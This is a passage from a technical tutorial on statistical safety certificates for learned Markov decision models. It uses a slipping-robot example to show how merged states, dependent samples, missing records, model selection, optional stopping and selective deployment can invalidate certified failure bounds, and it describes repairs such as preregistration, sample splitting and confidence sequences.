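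Starre and colleagues repair the proof with martingales, which are sequences of random quantities whose expected next change is always zero. For every departure from A, score 1 if the system went to B and 0 if it went to C, then subtract the probability of B in the detailed state it actually left. Nobody can compute this difference without seeing the detailed state, but its expected value is zero whatever happened earlier. A result called the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far the sum of such differences can drift. For N samples from a merged state in a model with |S̄| merged states, the estimated probabilities miss their target by more than ε in total with probability at most

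2^|S̄| · e^(−Nε²/8).

The corresponding exponent for independent samples is −Nε²/2, so the dependence costs roughly four times as many samples.

That is a modest loss, but the target is the mixture whose weights ω describe how often this particular run left each detailed state. If the run left state 1 on 70% of occasions and state 2 on 30%, the target is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. So the repaired inequality limits the distance between the counts and an average over the past run, not their distance from the probabilities that the system will face next.

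To get from there to a statement about future performance, the paper adds an assumption. Whenever two detailed states share a merged state, their probabilities of moving to any other merged state must differ by at most η_T, and their rewards by at most η_R. The main theorem then concerns R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by treating unfamiliar actions as if they earned the highest possible reward. With probability at least 1−δ, its expected return over T steps falls short of the best achievable by no more than 2ε + 3g, where

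g = T·η_R + ½·T(T−1)·η_T·|S̄|.

Here the horizon T is long enough for the best policy's return to come within ε of its long-run value. More data reduces ε but does not change g, whose second term grows with the square of T. With five merged states, 100 steps, equal rewards within each merged state and an η_T of only 0.001, the allowance 3g is about 74, while a 100-step run with rewards between 0 and 1 can earn at most 100.

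### Exact and approximate bisimulation

If η_T and η_R are both zero, merging does no harm. Computer scientists call two states bisimilar if they carry the same labels, such as "safe" or "failed", and have the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent states. After bisimilar states are merged, the model is still Markov, and every question about the labels can be answered correctly from it. Wet and dry floors would be bisimilar if the robot slipped equally often on both.

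Exact equality rarely holds in real systems. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that an arbitrarily small change in one transition probability can make two bisimilar states no longer bisimilar. Researchers therefore allow a tolerance, written η here. Two states are η-bisimilar if they have the same labels and, for any set of states that one of them can move into, the other moves into matching states with a probability at most η lower.

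Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, worked out what this tolerance means for whole runs. Start the system in one of two η-bisimilar states and let it make k moves. For any event that an observer can express in terms of the labels over those moves, the two starting points give probabilities that differ by at most

1 − (1−η)ᵏ ≤ kη.

The bound is tight, so no better one holds for all systems. With η = 0.001, it allows a difference of about 0.01 after 10 moves, 0.10 after 100 and 0.63 after 1,000.

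Even the smallest of these figures is large when failures are rare. Over the robot's two corridors, an η of 0.001 permits an error of about 0.002, nearly three times the certified bound of 0.0007. Yet two states that differ by this much can look the same in ordinary use. Bian and Abate show that an observer who sees one run and guesses which of two equally likely states it started from is right with probability at most one half plus half the bound above. For η = 0.001 and 100 moves, this is 55%, little better than chance.

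An auditor also has to check which definition of η a guarantee uses. A simpler definition in the literature only requires the probabilities of certain sets to differ by at most the tolerance. Bian and Abate found that under this simpler definition, the error in the probability of reaching a state can go to 1 within two steps, however small the tolerance is.

Using closeness to decide which states to merge is also complicated because two states can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Take three floors with slip rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.01, the second floor matches both the first and the third, but the first does not match the third. Merging all three would require a tolerance of 0.02. Spork and colleagues examine versions of approximate bisimulation that avoid such chains, so they are suitable for merging. They prove that for several of these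 versions, deciding whether two models are related is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method for large models.

### Widening the set, and where η comes from

A verifier can take η into account directly, by widening every interval by η on both sides. Each interval contains the mixture, with probability at least 1−δ for all of them together. The mixture is an average over the merged states, so every detailed state's own probability is within η of it. The widened set therefore contains all the detailed probabilities, and the certified bound holds for any weights and any policy. For the robot's original counts, this gives:

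| η | Highest slip rate in the set | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0264 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.0364 | 0.0013 |
| 0.05 | 0.0764 | 0.0058 |
| 0.199 | 0.2254 | 0.051 |

The last row uses the real difference between wet and dry floors. Its bound is more than ten times the robot's true failure probability, partly because it must also cover a robot sent out only on wet floors, which fails in 4% of crossings. Widening gives a valid bound here, but one that is probably too high to justify deploying the robot.

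The harder problem is that η has to come from outside the data. The 2,090 slips per corridor are compatible with an η of 0 and with an η of 0.199. No log of this kind can establish that η is small, although the double slips in it can show that η is not. If spilled oil makes slipping almost certain but none was spilled during the tests, the counts don't reflect that risk, and η still has to be large enough to cover it. Starre and colleagues assume that the rule for merging comes with known values of η_T and η_R. Bian and Abate cite an algorithm that finds all η-bisimilar pairs in a time that grows as the seventh power of the number of states, but it requires the exact transition probabilities of the detailed model. Someone who has only observed merged states has to get η from physics, from a separate experiment that records the detail, or from judgement.

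### Recent methods that learn the abstraction from data

Work from the last two years approaches the problem through physics. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds interval MDPs for systems whose equations of motion are unknown, without trying to estimate a mixture. For each region, action and next region, the interval has to run from the lowest to the highest transition probability found at any point in the starting region, so it doesn't matter which points the data came from.

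Their method needs a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how far apart two nearby starting points can end up after one step under the same random disturbance. If a region measures 10 centimetres across and the constant is 2, then every other point in the region would have landed within 20 centimetres of where the recorded one did. (A second constant does the same for small differences in the control input.) The program draws a box of that size around each recorded landing point. It counts only the boxes entirely inside the next region to get the lower end of an interval, and all the boxes that touch the region to get the upper end. It then applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to both counts. The Lipschitz constant serves the same purpose as η here, but engineers can shrink the error by choosing smaller regions.

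Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the resources needed by estimating each coordinate of the next state separately. In one test, a controller has to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. At 95% confidence, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 49% from 1,000 samples per region and action, 81% from 5,000 and 91% from 25,000. With 40,000 regions and three actions, the 91% guarantee took 3 billion simulated transitions. For a robot with two position and two velocity coordinates, the 2025 method ran out of memory, while the 2026 method guaranteed at least 87% from what works out at more than 180 billion transitions. A simulator can generate this much data for either test, but a physical robot cannot.

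The newer method also drops the usual assumption that the engineers know which transitions are possible. It therefore has to give every transition a non-zero upper bound on its probability, which makes some questions about the system's behaviour over unlimited time trivial.

These methods deal properly with states that the engineers have merged themselves. They still rest on the following premises:

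- **A complete and observed state.** Every sample contains the exact detailed state before and after the step, and nothing outside that state affects what comes next except fresh random disturbances.
- **Independent disturbances.** The disturbance at each step is independent of all earlier ones and always has the same distribution. The 2026 method also needs the disturbances to different coordinates to be independent of each other.
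- **A valid Lipschitz constant.** The constant may be too large but not too small. The 2025 paper mentions ways of estimating one from data, all of which need further assumptions, such as a prior over the dynamics or additional smoothness.

The wet floor violates the premise about disturbances. If the engineers don't record wetness, it is part of the disturbance. The same mopping wets both corridors, so the disturbance in the second corridor is not independent of that in the first. The certificate would then be false even if the boxes and counts were all correct.

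A moisture sensor would fix this by letting the model observe whether the floor is wet. Suppose the engineers repeat the 100,000 crossings and log 10,000 wet ones and 90,000 dry ones. The model now has five unknown rates: two slip rates for wet floors, two for dry floors, and the share of wet crossings. With δ = 0.01 split five ways, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure probability at 0.048 on wet floors, 0.00005 on dry floors and 0.0051 overall. The overall bound is somewhat better than the 0.0061 from adding memory, but the separate bounds are more useful because the engineers can now tell the robot to wait until the floor is dry and certify that policy at no more than 5 failures in 100,000 crossings, compared with 70 on the original certificate.

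## Checking how the samples were gathered

The moisture sensor fixed the problem with the robot's states, but the five new intervals still come from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples. Logged samples are rarely independent. A log usually records trajectories, which are runs where each step starts where the previous one ended, and someone chose which robots ran and how often.

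### From trajectories to independent draws

Papers in this field tend to describe their data as trajectories and then, within a sentence or two, treat them as independent draws. Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) accept data from trajectories as well as from a simulator. They "view" the number of moves from s to s′ as a binomial observation, meaning the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials with the same chance of success. One section later, they call the same data "i.i.d. transition samples", meaning independent and identically distributed. In one set of experiments, however, the program changes its sampling policy whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles, so later samples depend on earlier ones.

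It is common to treat the transitions in a trajectory as independent samples. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) justifies this by the Markov property, which lets the analyst split a trajectory into independent experiments. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) likewise treats each recorded transition as an independent coin toss.

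This is mostly right, and a thought experiment shows why. Suppose every state and action has a long list of next states, drawn independently in advance. The system reads the first entry on its first visit to that state and action, the second on its second visit, and so on. A Markov system run this way behaves exactly like the real one. Whatever route it takes, the first n entries of a list are n independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for any n the analyst fixed beforehand. It doesn't matter if some runs never reach the nth visit, because an interval computed after n visits can only miss if the first n entries were unrepresentative. Starre and colleagues cite an earlier, similar proof for systems that may enter a region and never return. They add that the proof needs identically distributed draws, which merged states don't provide.

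### Visit counts that depend on the results

Usually nobody fixes n in advance, because the number of visits depends on the run. This is harmless in the two-corridor example because each crossing visits a state at most once, and a slip in the second corridor doesn't affect how many later crossings get there. The number of crossings that reached the second corridor after a slip, 2,090, was random, but it gives no information about what happened next. Given this count, the number of second slips is therefore binomial.

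The binomial description fails when earlier results affect which samples are collected next. Suppose a program tries a route that succeeds half the time. It abandons the route after a failed first attempt and tries once more after a successful one. The recorded success rate is then 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. Its average is 0.375, although each attempt had a 0.5 chance of success.

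Pooling can have a similar effect. Suppose a robot crosses two corridors with the same slip rate and stops at its first slip. If a crossing has only one trial, the robot must have slipped on it, so the slip count is always one, whereas a binomial count could also be zero. An appendix to the 2026 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues nevertheless describes pooled successes as binomial, given the pooled number of trials.

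A simple repair is to split the error allowance among all the visit counts that could have occurred. With up to 100,000 visits, this increases the robot's half-width from 0.0055 to 0.0094 and raises the certified bound from 0.0007 to about 0.0009. The confidence sequences that Kueffner and colleagues use refine this idea by holding at all sample sizes at once. They also remain valid if testing is stopped because the result looks good.

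Steered sampling can also make the intervals depend on one another. Meggendorfer and colleagues allow each interval a slightly larger share of the error than the union bound does, but their proof requires the intervals to be independent. The union bound remains valid when they are dependent, and using it instead makes almost no difference for the robot.

### A hundred robots with a hundred thousand crossings

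The problem is more serious when the imagined lists themselves are wrong. Suppose the floors are always dry and slipping depends on the wheels instead. The 100,000 test crossings come from 100 robots that made 1,000 each. Each robot independently had a 10% chance of leaving the factory with worn wheels. Worn wheels slip with probability 0.2 in each corridor and unworn wheels with probability 0.001, so a robot picked at random from the factory slips with probability 0.0209, as before.

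Wear is a hidden state, just as wetness was, so multiplying the two slip rates again gives the wrong failure probability. On the wet floors, though, each interval was at least correct for its own corridor. Here the intervals go wrong as well, because the same wheels made 1,000 crossings. The calculation for one corridor runs as follows:

1. If the 100,000 crossings were independent, the observed slip rate would have a variance of 0.0209 × 0.9791 / 100,000, or about 0.0000002.
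2. A robot's own slip rate is either 0.2 or 0.001. Its variance from robot to robot is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.199² ≈ 0.00356.
3. Luck within a robot's 1,000 crossings adds (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00002, for a total of 0.00358.
4. Averaging over 100 independent robots divides this by 100, which gives 0.0000358 and a standard error of 0.0060.
5. Independent crossings would have the same variance if there were 0.0209 × 0.9791 / 0.0000358 of them, or about 570.

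Statisticians call this last figure the effective sample size. At that size, the half-width of 0.0055 is less than one standard error, down from about twelve.

Almost all the variation comes from the number of worn robots among the hundred. With ten of them, the observed slip rate is close to 0.0209, and each worn robot more or fewer changes it by about 0.002. The interval therefore contains the true rate if the engineers tested between 8 and 12 worn robots, which has a probability of 0.596. A few cases with 7 or 13 bring the total to about 61%. An interval with a nominal confidence of 99.5% thus contains the true rate in only about 60% of repetitions, and in about 20% it lies entirely below the true rate. The uncertainty set for both corridors contains the true rates in at most about 60% of repetitions, since the same wheels crossed both.

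The Clopper–Pearson interval, which looked like the better choice earlier, contains the true value in only about 14% of repetitions. The extra width of the Hoeffding interval had hidden part of the problem.

If each robot makes m crossings and n is the total, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m−1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between slips in two crossings by the same robot, here 0.174. The same 100,000 crossings are worth very different amounts depending on how many robots made them:

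| Robots | Crossings each | Effective sample size | Coverage of the 99.5% Hoeffding interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 39,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5,500 | about 99.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 570 | about 61% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 57 | about 39% |

Running the same hundred robots for longer would help very little. Even after a million crossings each, the effective sample size would be only about 574.

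The original interval is valid if the certificate concerns the average slip rate of these hundred robots, with their wheels as they are. Given the wheels, the crossings are independent but have different slip probabilities, which Hoeffding's inequality permits. The guarantee no longer holds if someone extends it to the next robot from the factory, which is presumably what the certificate is for.

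The independent unit for that claim is the robot. A hundred robots give a hundred independent slip rates between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.17. The engineers can validly certify a slip rate of at most 0.19, but that bound is nearly useless.

Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) give a more informative guarantee for this kind of data. They assume a collection of environments drawn from an unknown distribution, such as a drone's flying conditions on different days. They train a policy on one group of environments. For each environment in a separate verification group, they build an interval MDP from its own trajectories and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance there. The final guarantee bounds the probability that the policy will perform below a stated level in a new environment. If the engineers knew the failure probability of each of the hundred robots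 exactly, the classical form of the argument would let them say, with 99% confidence, that at most 4.5% of future robots are worse than the worst of the hundred (0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). Schnitzer and colleagues extend this argument to performances known only to within a confidence interval. Users can also discard the worst few environments, which raises the stated performance level but also raises the bound on the probability of falling below it.

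All this still assumes independence, but between robots rather than between individual samples. If the hundred robots got their wheels from a single bad delivery, they are closer to one independent unit than to a hundred.

### Martingales and mixing

The proofs can replace independence with a weaker premise, such as the martingale structure used earlier for the merged states. For a slip rate p, this premise requires that the probability of a slip on the next visit is p given everything that happened before, including the decision to make that visit. Visits may then depend on earlier results in any way. For a fixed number of visits, the sharper forms of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality give the same half-width as for independent draws. If the number of visits is random, the bound needs the same correction as before.

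*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) deals with systems where several players act at once. Its learner gathers runs in batches, and the paper assumes that the runs within a batch are independent given everything in the earlier batches. An auditor can check this assumption against the test protocol.

Allowing for steered sampling need not make the guaranteed range much wider. The 2026 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues compares its method with confidence sets adapted from bandit problems, in which a program's choices depend on earlier rewards. On the Mars rover, these sets put the probability of success between 0.476 and 0.525, a range less than twice as wide as the one from the paper's own method.

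The program that abandons routes satisfies the martingale premise if its states are right. The hundred robots don't satisfy it, because after a robot has slipped 50 times in 250 crossings, its probability of slipping next time is very close to 0.2, not 0.0209.

Proofs for a single long run without restarts usually assume mixing, which means that observations far apart in time are nearly independent. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps after which the starting point hardly matters. A proof that relies on mixing requires a known upper limit on this time for the system under the policy that gathered the data. The longer the mixing time, the fewer independent draws the run is equivalent to.

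One robot with sound wheels might cross 100,000 times in a row, with the original wet and dry slip rates. If wet spells last 111 crossings on average and dry spells 1,000, with no fixed schedule, the floor is again wet a tenth of the time, and the effective sample size is about 2,800. If both kinds of spell last ten times as long, it drops to about 290. Wheel wear would be a worse problem because worn wheels stay worn, so a single robot's record, however long, can't represent the mix of sound and worn wheels.

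Engineers can't safely use the log to estimate the mixing time and then use that estimate to argue that the run was long enough, because a run too short to show the slow changes will make the estimate too low. Suppose the spells are a thousand times longer than at first, so that wet spells last about 111,000 crossings and dry spells a million. There is then an 81% chance that the floor stays dry for the whole run of 100,000 crossings. If it does, the log shows about 100 slips per corridor, scattered as if at random, and any estimate of the mixing time from it will be too low. The engineers would certify a failure probability of at most 0.00004, when the long-run figure is 0.0040.

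So a mixing bound taken from the same data can be circular unless outside information supports it, such as a known minimum share of time the system spends in each state. The bound isn't easy to derive from the model either. Meggendorfer and colleagues remark that the mixing time of an MDP is as hard to compute as the value the verifier is trying to compute.

### Visits and records that are missing

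Even independent samples give no information about a state and action that were never sampled. The interval from 0 to 1 for such a pair is valid as long as the pair stays in the model. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* gives a formula for how much exploration is enough. If each run reaches an unvisited pair with probability at least r, then (1/r) · ln(1/δ) runs, rounded up, include at least one such visit with probability at least 1−δ. For a loading bay that the robot enters once in 50,000 crossings, 99.9% certainty of at least one visit takes about 345,000 crossings. The lower limit r must be known in advance, and a single visit barely narrows an interval.

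Some states are so hard to reach that it makes sense to leave them out. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests for this by rewarding a learning program only when it reaches a given state. The program's success yields a confidence interval for the best chance any policy has of reaching that state, and the method drops states for which this chance is below a threshold. A safety case could do the same if it counted every visit to a dropped state as a failure. Dropping 20 state-and-step combinations, each reachable with probability at most 0.00001, would add at most 0.0002 to the certified bound.

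Outcomes that the engineers declared impossible need similar treatment. Suppose the model has no transition for a robot that tips over, and none did in 100,000 crossings. An exact binomial calculation at 99.5% confidence still allows a probability of up to 0.000053 in each corridor. If tipping over counts as failure, that adds about 0.0001 to the bound of 0.0007, which the engineers could accept. The same addition would triple the dry-floor certificate of 0.00005. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a way to establish the list of successors from data when every non-zero probability is known to be at least some minimum. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the successors already seen sum to more than 1 minus this minimum, the list must be complete.

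Missing records are harder to notice than missing visits. Meggendorfer and colleagues call their methods agnostic of how the samples were obtained, and they include batches of past data that the analyst didn't control. Their formulas accept any batch, but the guarantee of coverage depends on nobody having selected the records by their outcome.

If the robot in the wet-floor example uploads its log only on arrival, the engineers never receive the roughly 400 crossings with two slips. They have 99,600 records, about 1,690 of which include a slip in the first corridor, and none of these includes a second slip. Adding memory to the state previously produced a valid bound of 0.0061, but on the filtered log it produces about 0.001, a quarter of the true failure probability. The filtered log also lacks the pattern that would have revealed the hidden state.

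Engineers can guard against this with a counter that numbers each crossing before it starts and stores the number outside the robot. An auditor can then compare the crossings started with the records delivered and count each missing record as a failure, which restores the 400 failures in this case. This can also make the estimate too pessimistic, such as when a flat battery rather than a slip interrupted the upload, but the engineers can correct that by finding out what happened to those robots.

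## Checking for data reuse, model selection and selective reporting

A complete log of independent crossings can still lead to a false certificate if the engineers study it before deciding how to analyse it. The proof assumes that they settled the analysis in advance, but people often look at their data before deciding which policy to deploy, how to define the states, whether to leave out a bad day of testing, and when to stop testing. Some of these decisions can raise the probability of a false certificate to many times the error allowance δ. A decision does not raise this probability if the bound holds for every option the engineers might have picked whenever a single uncertainty set contains the true model.

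### Choosing the policy or the property

If the engineers compute the uncertainty set by a rule they fixed beforehand, they can search for the best policy without a correction, because coverage makes the bounds for all policies valid at once. The same holds for choosing the property to verify, such as "never slip twice", since the verifier takes the maximum over the same set for every property. The engineers can therefore try thousands of combinations of policy and property and report the most favorable one. The reported bound can be wrong only if coverage fails, which has probability at most δ.

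Schnitzer and colleagues state their theorem for one policy at a time, then apply it to the robust policy, which their program has computed from the data. This step is sound because their proof shows that the bounds for all policies hold simultaneously. A separate guarantee for each policy would not be enough, because the samples that make a bound fail could differ between policies, and a search could find a policy whose bound fails on the actual samples.

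When no uncertainty set covers all the policies, a guarantee may not hold for a policy chosen using the same data that validates it. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) validates a controller by running it in random simulated scenarios and counting the violations. Its theorem requires those scenarios to be independent of the controller, so the designer can't reuse scenarios that were used to design it. New scenarios require no additional data, because a probabilistic model fitted to the existing data can generate any number of them. However, the theorem also assumes that the true system is a draw from that model, and running more simulated scenarios can't test that assumption.

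A customer who has seen the robot's log might ask for the probability of any slip. The engineers can use the existing set to bound it by 1 − (1−0.0264)² ≈ 0.052. This bound and the original bound of 0.0007 hold simultaneously with 99% confidence. If the customer asks about the robot tipping over, though, the engineers have to add a state and estimate a new probability, which changes the model.

### Choosing the model

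Every way of defining the states leads to a different uncertainty set, and each set has its own chance of missing. Suppose the engineers try 20 candidate abstractions, each at δ = 0.05. If the misses were independent and each had the full 5% probability, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Whether this matters depends on how the engineers choose which one to publish. One of the 20 drawn at random misses 5% of the time, but the one with the lowest certified bound is likely to be a miss, because an uncertainty set that lies too low produces a low bound. In the worst case, where each bound is wrong whenever its set misses, the lowest bound is wrong whenever any of the 20 is, which happens 64% of the time.

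The candidates share a log, so their misses are not independent. If they all missed on the same data sets, the chance of at least one miss would be only 5%. If no two ever missed together, it would be 20 × 5% = 100%. Engineers who don't know where between 5% and 100% the chance falls have no guarantee for the best of the 20.

All this assumes that the 20 abstractions are correct. On the mopped floors, the certified bound on the robot's failure probability was 0.0007 with the five-state model and 0.0061 with the model with memory, while the true probability was 0.0040. Someone comparing the two models by their bounds would choose the five-state model, which leaves out the danger. A statistical correction for having tried two models would not help, because no pair of slip rates would make the five-state model correct.

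Choosing the interval formula after seeing the results also weakens the guarantee. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) quantifies this for conformal prediction, a family of methods that give each prediction a set of outcomes with a stated chance of containing the true one. Users may choose among several valid sets if a stability condition limits how strongly the choice depends on the data. A final error of α then requires each set to start with an error of only (α − τ)e^(−η), where η and τ describe that dependence. With η = 1 and τ = 0, a final confidence of 95% requires starting with sets at about 98.2%.

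Leaving out records is harmless only if the rule for doing so ignores the outcome. The engineers can decide beforehand to discard every run in which the camera failed to start, if camera failures are unrelated to slips. If they instead discard the day with the most slips as "unrepresentative", they lower the slip rate in the log without changing the floor. Choosing a model class, including whether to pool two corridors or assume a particular formula for the slip rates, is likewise harmless only if the choice ignores the outcomes. The Mars rover's narrow range was legitimate because the researchers knew the formulas independently of the data. If they had tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted best, they would have had to account for all the others.

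### Looking at the results as they come in

Engineers may also keep testing until the certified bound drops below their target. Each look at the growing log is another chance for the bound to fall below the target by luck. Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, usually for a significance test that, when run once, has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives figures that Armitage and colleagues published in 1969, in which that chance rises to 14.2% with five equally spaced looks, 37.4% with 100 and 53.0% with 1,000. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that McPherson found an error rate of nearly 20% for ten looks.

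The looks share data, so the error grows more slowly than it would across independent tests (40% for ten), but it still has no useful upper limit. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that a test without a fixed end cannot keep the same significance threshold at every look. If the number of looks is planned, a stricter threshold is enough to control the total error. McPherson's ten looks have a total error of 5% if each uses a threshold of 1.07%. He insisted that the trial's protocol state the number and timing of the looks beforehand.

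Confidence sequences remove the need for a schedule. They are series of intervals, one for each sample size n, that satisfy

P( θ ∈ Cₙ for every n ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1−δ,

where θ is the unknown quantity. An ordinary confidence interval has this probability only at a single n chosen in advance. Because one event now covers every sample size, the choice of when to stop becomes free, for the same reason that the choice of policy is free.

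*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. Sample size n receives the share δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) of the error allowance. These shares add up to δ over all n, so Hoeffding intervals computed with them hold together by the union bound. For each of the robot's slip rates, which has an allowance of 0.005, the half-width after 100,000 crossings is

√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ) ≈ 0.0121.

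That is about 2.2 times the original half-width, and the certified bound rises from 0.0007 to 0.0011.

A sharper formula comes from Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. Rescaled to quantities between 0 and 1, it gives

0.85 · √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / n ),

or 0.0076 for the robot, with a certified bound of 0.0008. The researchers also report that one of their constructions stays less than twice as wide as the standard approximate interval for a fixed sample, over five orders of magnitude in sample size. For the freedom to stop at any moment, this is a modest price.

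Some confidence sequences are only asymptotic: they rely on large-sample approximations. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes these from the kind that Howard and colleagues construct. An auditor should ask which kind a certificate uses, particularly if δ is very small, and which interval the engineers monitored. The Hoeffding interval for slips is so wide that repeated looks would do little damage in practice, but the Clopper–Pearson interval has much less slack, so stopping at a convenient moment would be a real problem.

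### Deploying only what passes

A certificate usually decides whether a system goes into use, and this decision depends on the data as well. The bound p + δ derived earlier limits the probability that the engineers both deploy the robot and see it fail. A customer who receives a deployed robot needs the probability of failure given that it passed. Let q be the probability that the tests end in deployment:

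1. When coverage holds and the engineers deploy, the robot fails with probability at most p. This case contributes at most p·q.
2. Coverage fails with probability at most δ, so deployment and failure without coverage contribute at most δ.
3. Dividing the sum p·q + δ by q gives

P( fail | deploy ) ≤ p + δ/q.

The bound is nearly the same as before if the robot is almost certain to pass, but it becomes much worse when few candidates pass. With p = 0.0007, δ = 0.01 and q = 0.5, it is 0.0207.

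Suppose a firm submits 1,000 robot designs for certification, each with its own test data. Ten are good enough and pass. The other 990 have failure probabilities above p, so each can pass only if its uncertainty set misses. In the worst case, the procedure uses its whole error allowance and passes 1% of them, or about ten. The firm deploys about 20 designs, so q is 0.02, and

P( fail | deploy ) ≤ 0.0007 + 0.01/0.02 ≈ 0.50.

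About half of the deployed designs then have false certificates, which do not limit how often those designs fail. The 99% confidence stated on each certificate is still correct for the procedure that produced it.

A customer can't work out q from one certificate. If the firm publishes its 20 successes and not its 980 failures, outsiders can't tell that anything is wrong, so an auditor needs a register of every submission. It also helps to reduce δ. With δ at 0.00001, the expected number of bad designs that pass is about 0.01 and the bound falls to roughly 0.0017, but the good designs need about 2.2 times as many test crossings to keep their certified bound at 0.0007.

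Statisticians call the general problem selective inference. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a guarantee which holds on average over all cases may fail for the cases that a data-dependent rule selects. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) constructs prediction sets whose coverage holds given that the rule selected the case. No such construction exists for a robot design whose failure probability is above p. That design can pass only when coverage fails, so the probability of coverage given that it passed is zero for any δ.

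### What the repairs cost

The easiest remedy is to register the analysis. Before testing starts, the engineers give someone else a dated document that fixes the states, the interval formula, the rules for leaving out records, the stopping rule and the condition for deployment. Registration does not increase the certified bound, but it requires the engineers to know enough about the system in advance. If they later learn from the data that the states were wrong, they need a new analysis and usually new data.

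Researchers can also list all the candidate models and divide the failure probability δ among them, so that all the confidence sets hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The list has to include the models they tried and abandoned, and any they would have tried if the data had looked different.

Alternatively, the engineers can split the sample. They explore one part of the log freely, settle on a model, and compute the intervals from the other part, which they have not touched. This allows any choice of model, including one that nobody had thought of beforehand. The following table compares the costs for the robot, with the same observed slip rate of 0.0209 and a total δ of 0.01:

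| Repair | Half-width | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Registered analysis | 0.0055 | 0.00070 |
| 10% of crossings for choosing, 90% for the intervals | 0.0058 | 0.00071 |
| Correction for 20 listed candidates | 0.0067 | 0.00076 |
| Confidence sequence of Howard and colleagues | 0.0076 | 0.00081 |
| Half for choosing, half for the intervals | 0.0077 | 0.00082 |

Correcting for a list of candidates widens the intervals only a little. Giving up half the crossings widens them as much as dividing δ among 400 candidates would. Splitting is still the better choice when the engineers can't write the list down. The exploratory part can be small, which barely widens the intervals, as long as it is large enough to reveal problems with the states.

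The two parts must also be independent. If the same hundred robots supply crossings to both, and unusually many of them have worn wheels, both parts are skewed in the same way and the second can't correct the error in the first. The engineers should put all of a robot's crossings in the same part.

Some procedures can reuse data safely because of their design. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) studies filters with several stages, each of which sets its threshold from a group of calibration cases. Reusing the surviving cases at the next stage can break the guarantee if the case that set the threshold is among them. Reuse is valid if only cases strictly below the threshold survive and the scoring rule is fixed. Refitting the scoring rule to cases already seen can break the guarantee again, and the paper's remedy is to use a fresh group of cases.

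### The reusable holdout

The reserved part of a split sample provides an independent check only once. If the engineers revise a model because of its result on the reserved part, that part has influenced the new model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much this can distort the results in an experiment with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 reserved records, called the holdout set. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels, chosen at random with equal probability, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

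A simulated analyst used a common procedure to build a classifier. She kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and holdout sets, took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and used their votes to predict the label. The classifier was right for over 63% of the holdout records, but on fresh data it would be right half the time. Each attribute had passed the check because of a small chance correlation in the holdout set, and together these 500 correlations made the classifier look accurate.

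The researchers' remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the holdout set. For each quantity that the analyst wants to check, the program compares the average in the training set with the average in the holdout set:

- If they differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the program returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two agree.
- If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget is exhausted, it stops answering.

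The proof uses differential privacy, which researchers developed as a property of randomized algorithms that protects personal data. Changing any single record hardly alters the distribution of the program's answers, so an analyst can't learn enough about particular records to overfit to them. In the same experiment, Thresholdout reported the classifier's accuracy to within its threshold of 0.04. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

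The reusable holdout allows a number of questions exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the theorem are very large. For 20 questions, an error probability of 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 and a budget of one overfitted question, the formula requires about 113 million holdout records. If the 20 questions are fixed in advance, correcting for them with Hoeffding's inequality requires about 33,000. The experiment used weaker settings than the proof requires. For a safety certificate, where even an error of 0.01 in the slip rate is large, the reusable holdout is more useful for demonstrating the danger of data reuse than as a practical fix.

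### Redesigning until the system passes

When a system fails verification, developers usually change it and try again, often on the same data. Whether this weakens the guarantee depends on what they change. If they change only the policy, and the model is right, repeated attempts don't weaken it. If they change the robot itself, for example by fitting softer wheels, the old log no longer applies and they have to collect new data. Reuse is harder to deal with when they change the model's states, or when the check is a direct test on a fixed set of cases.

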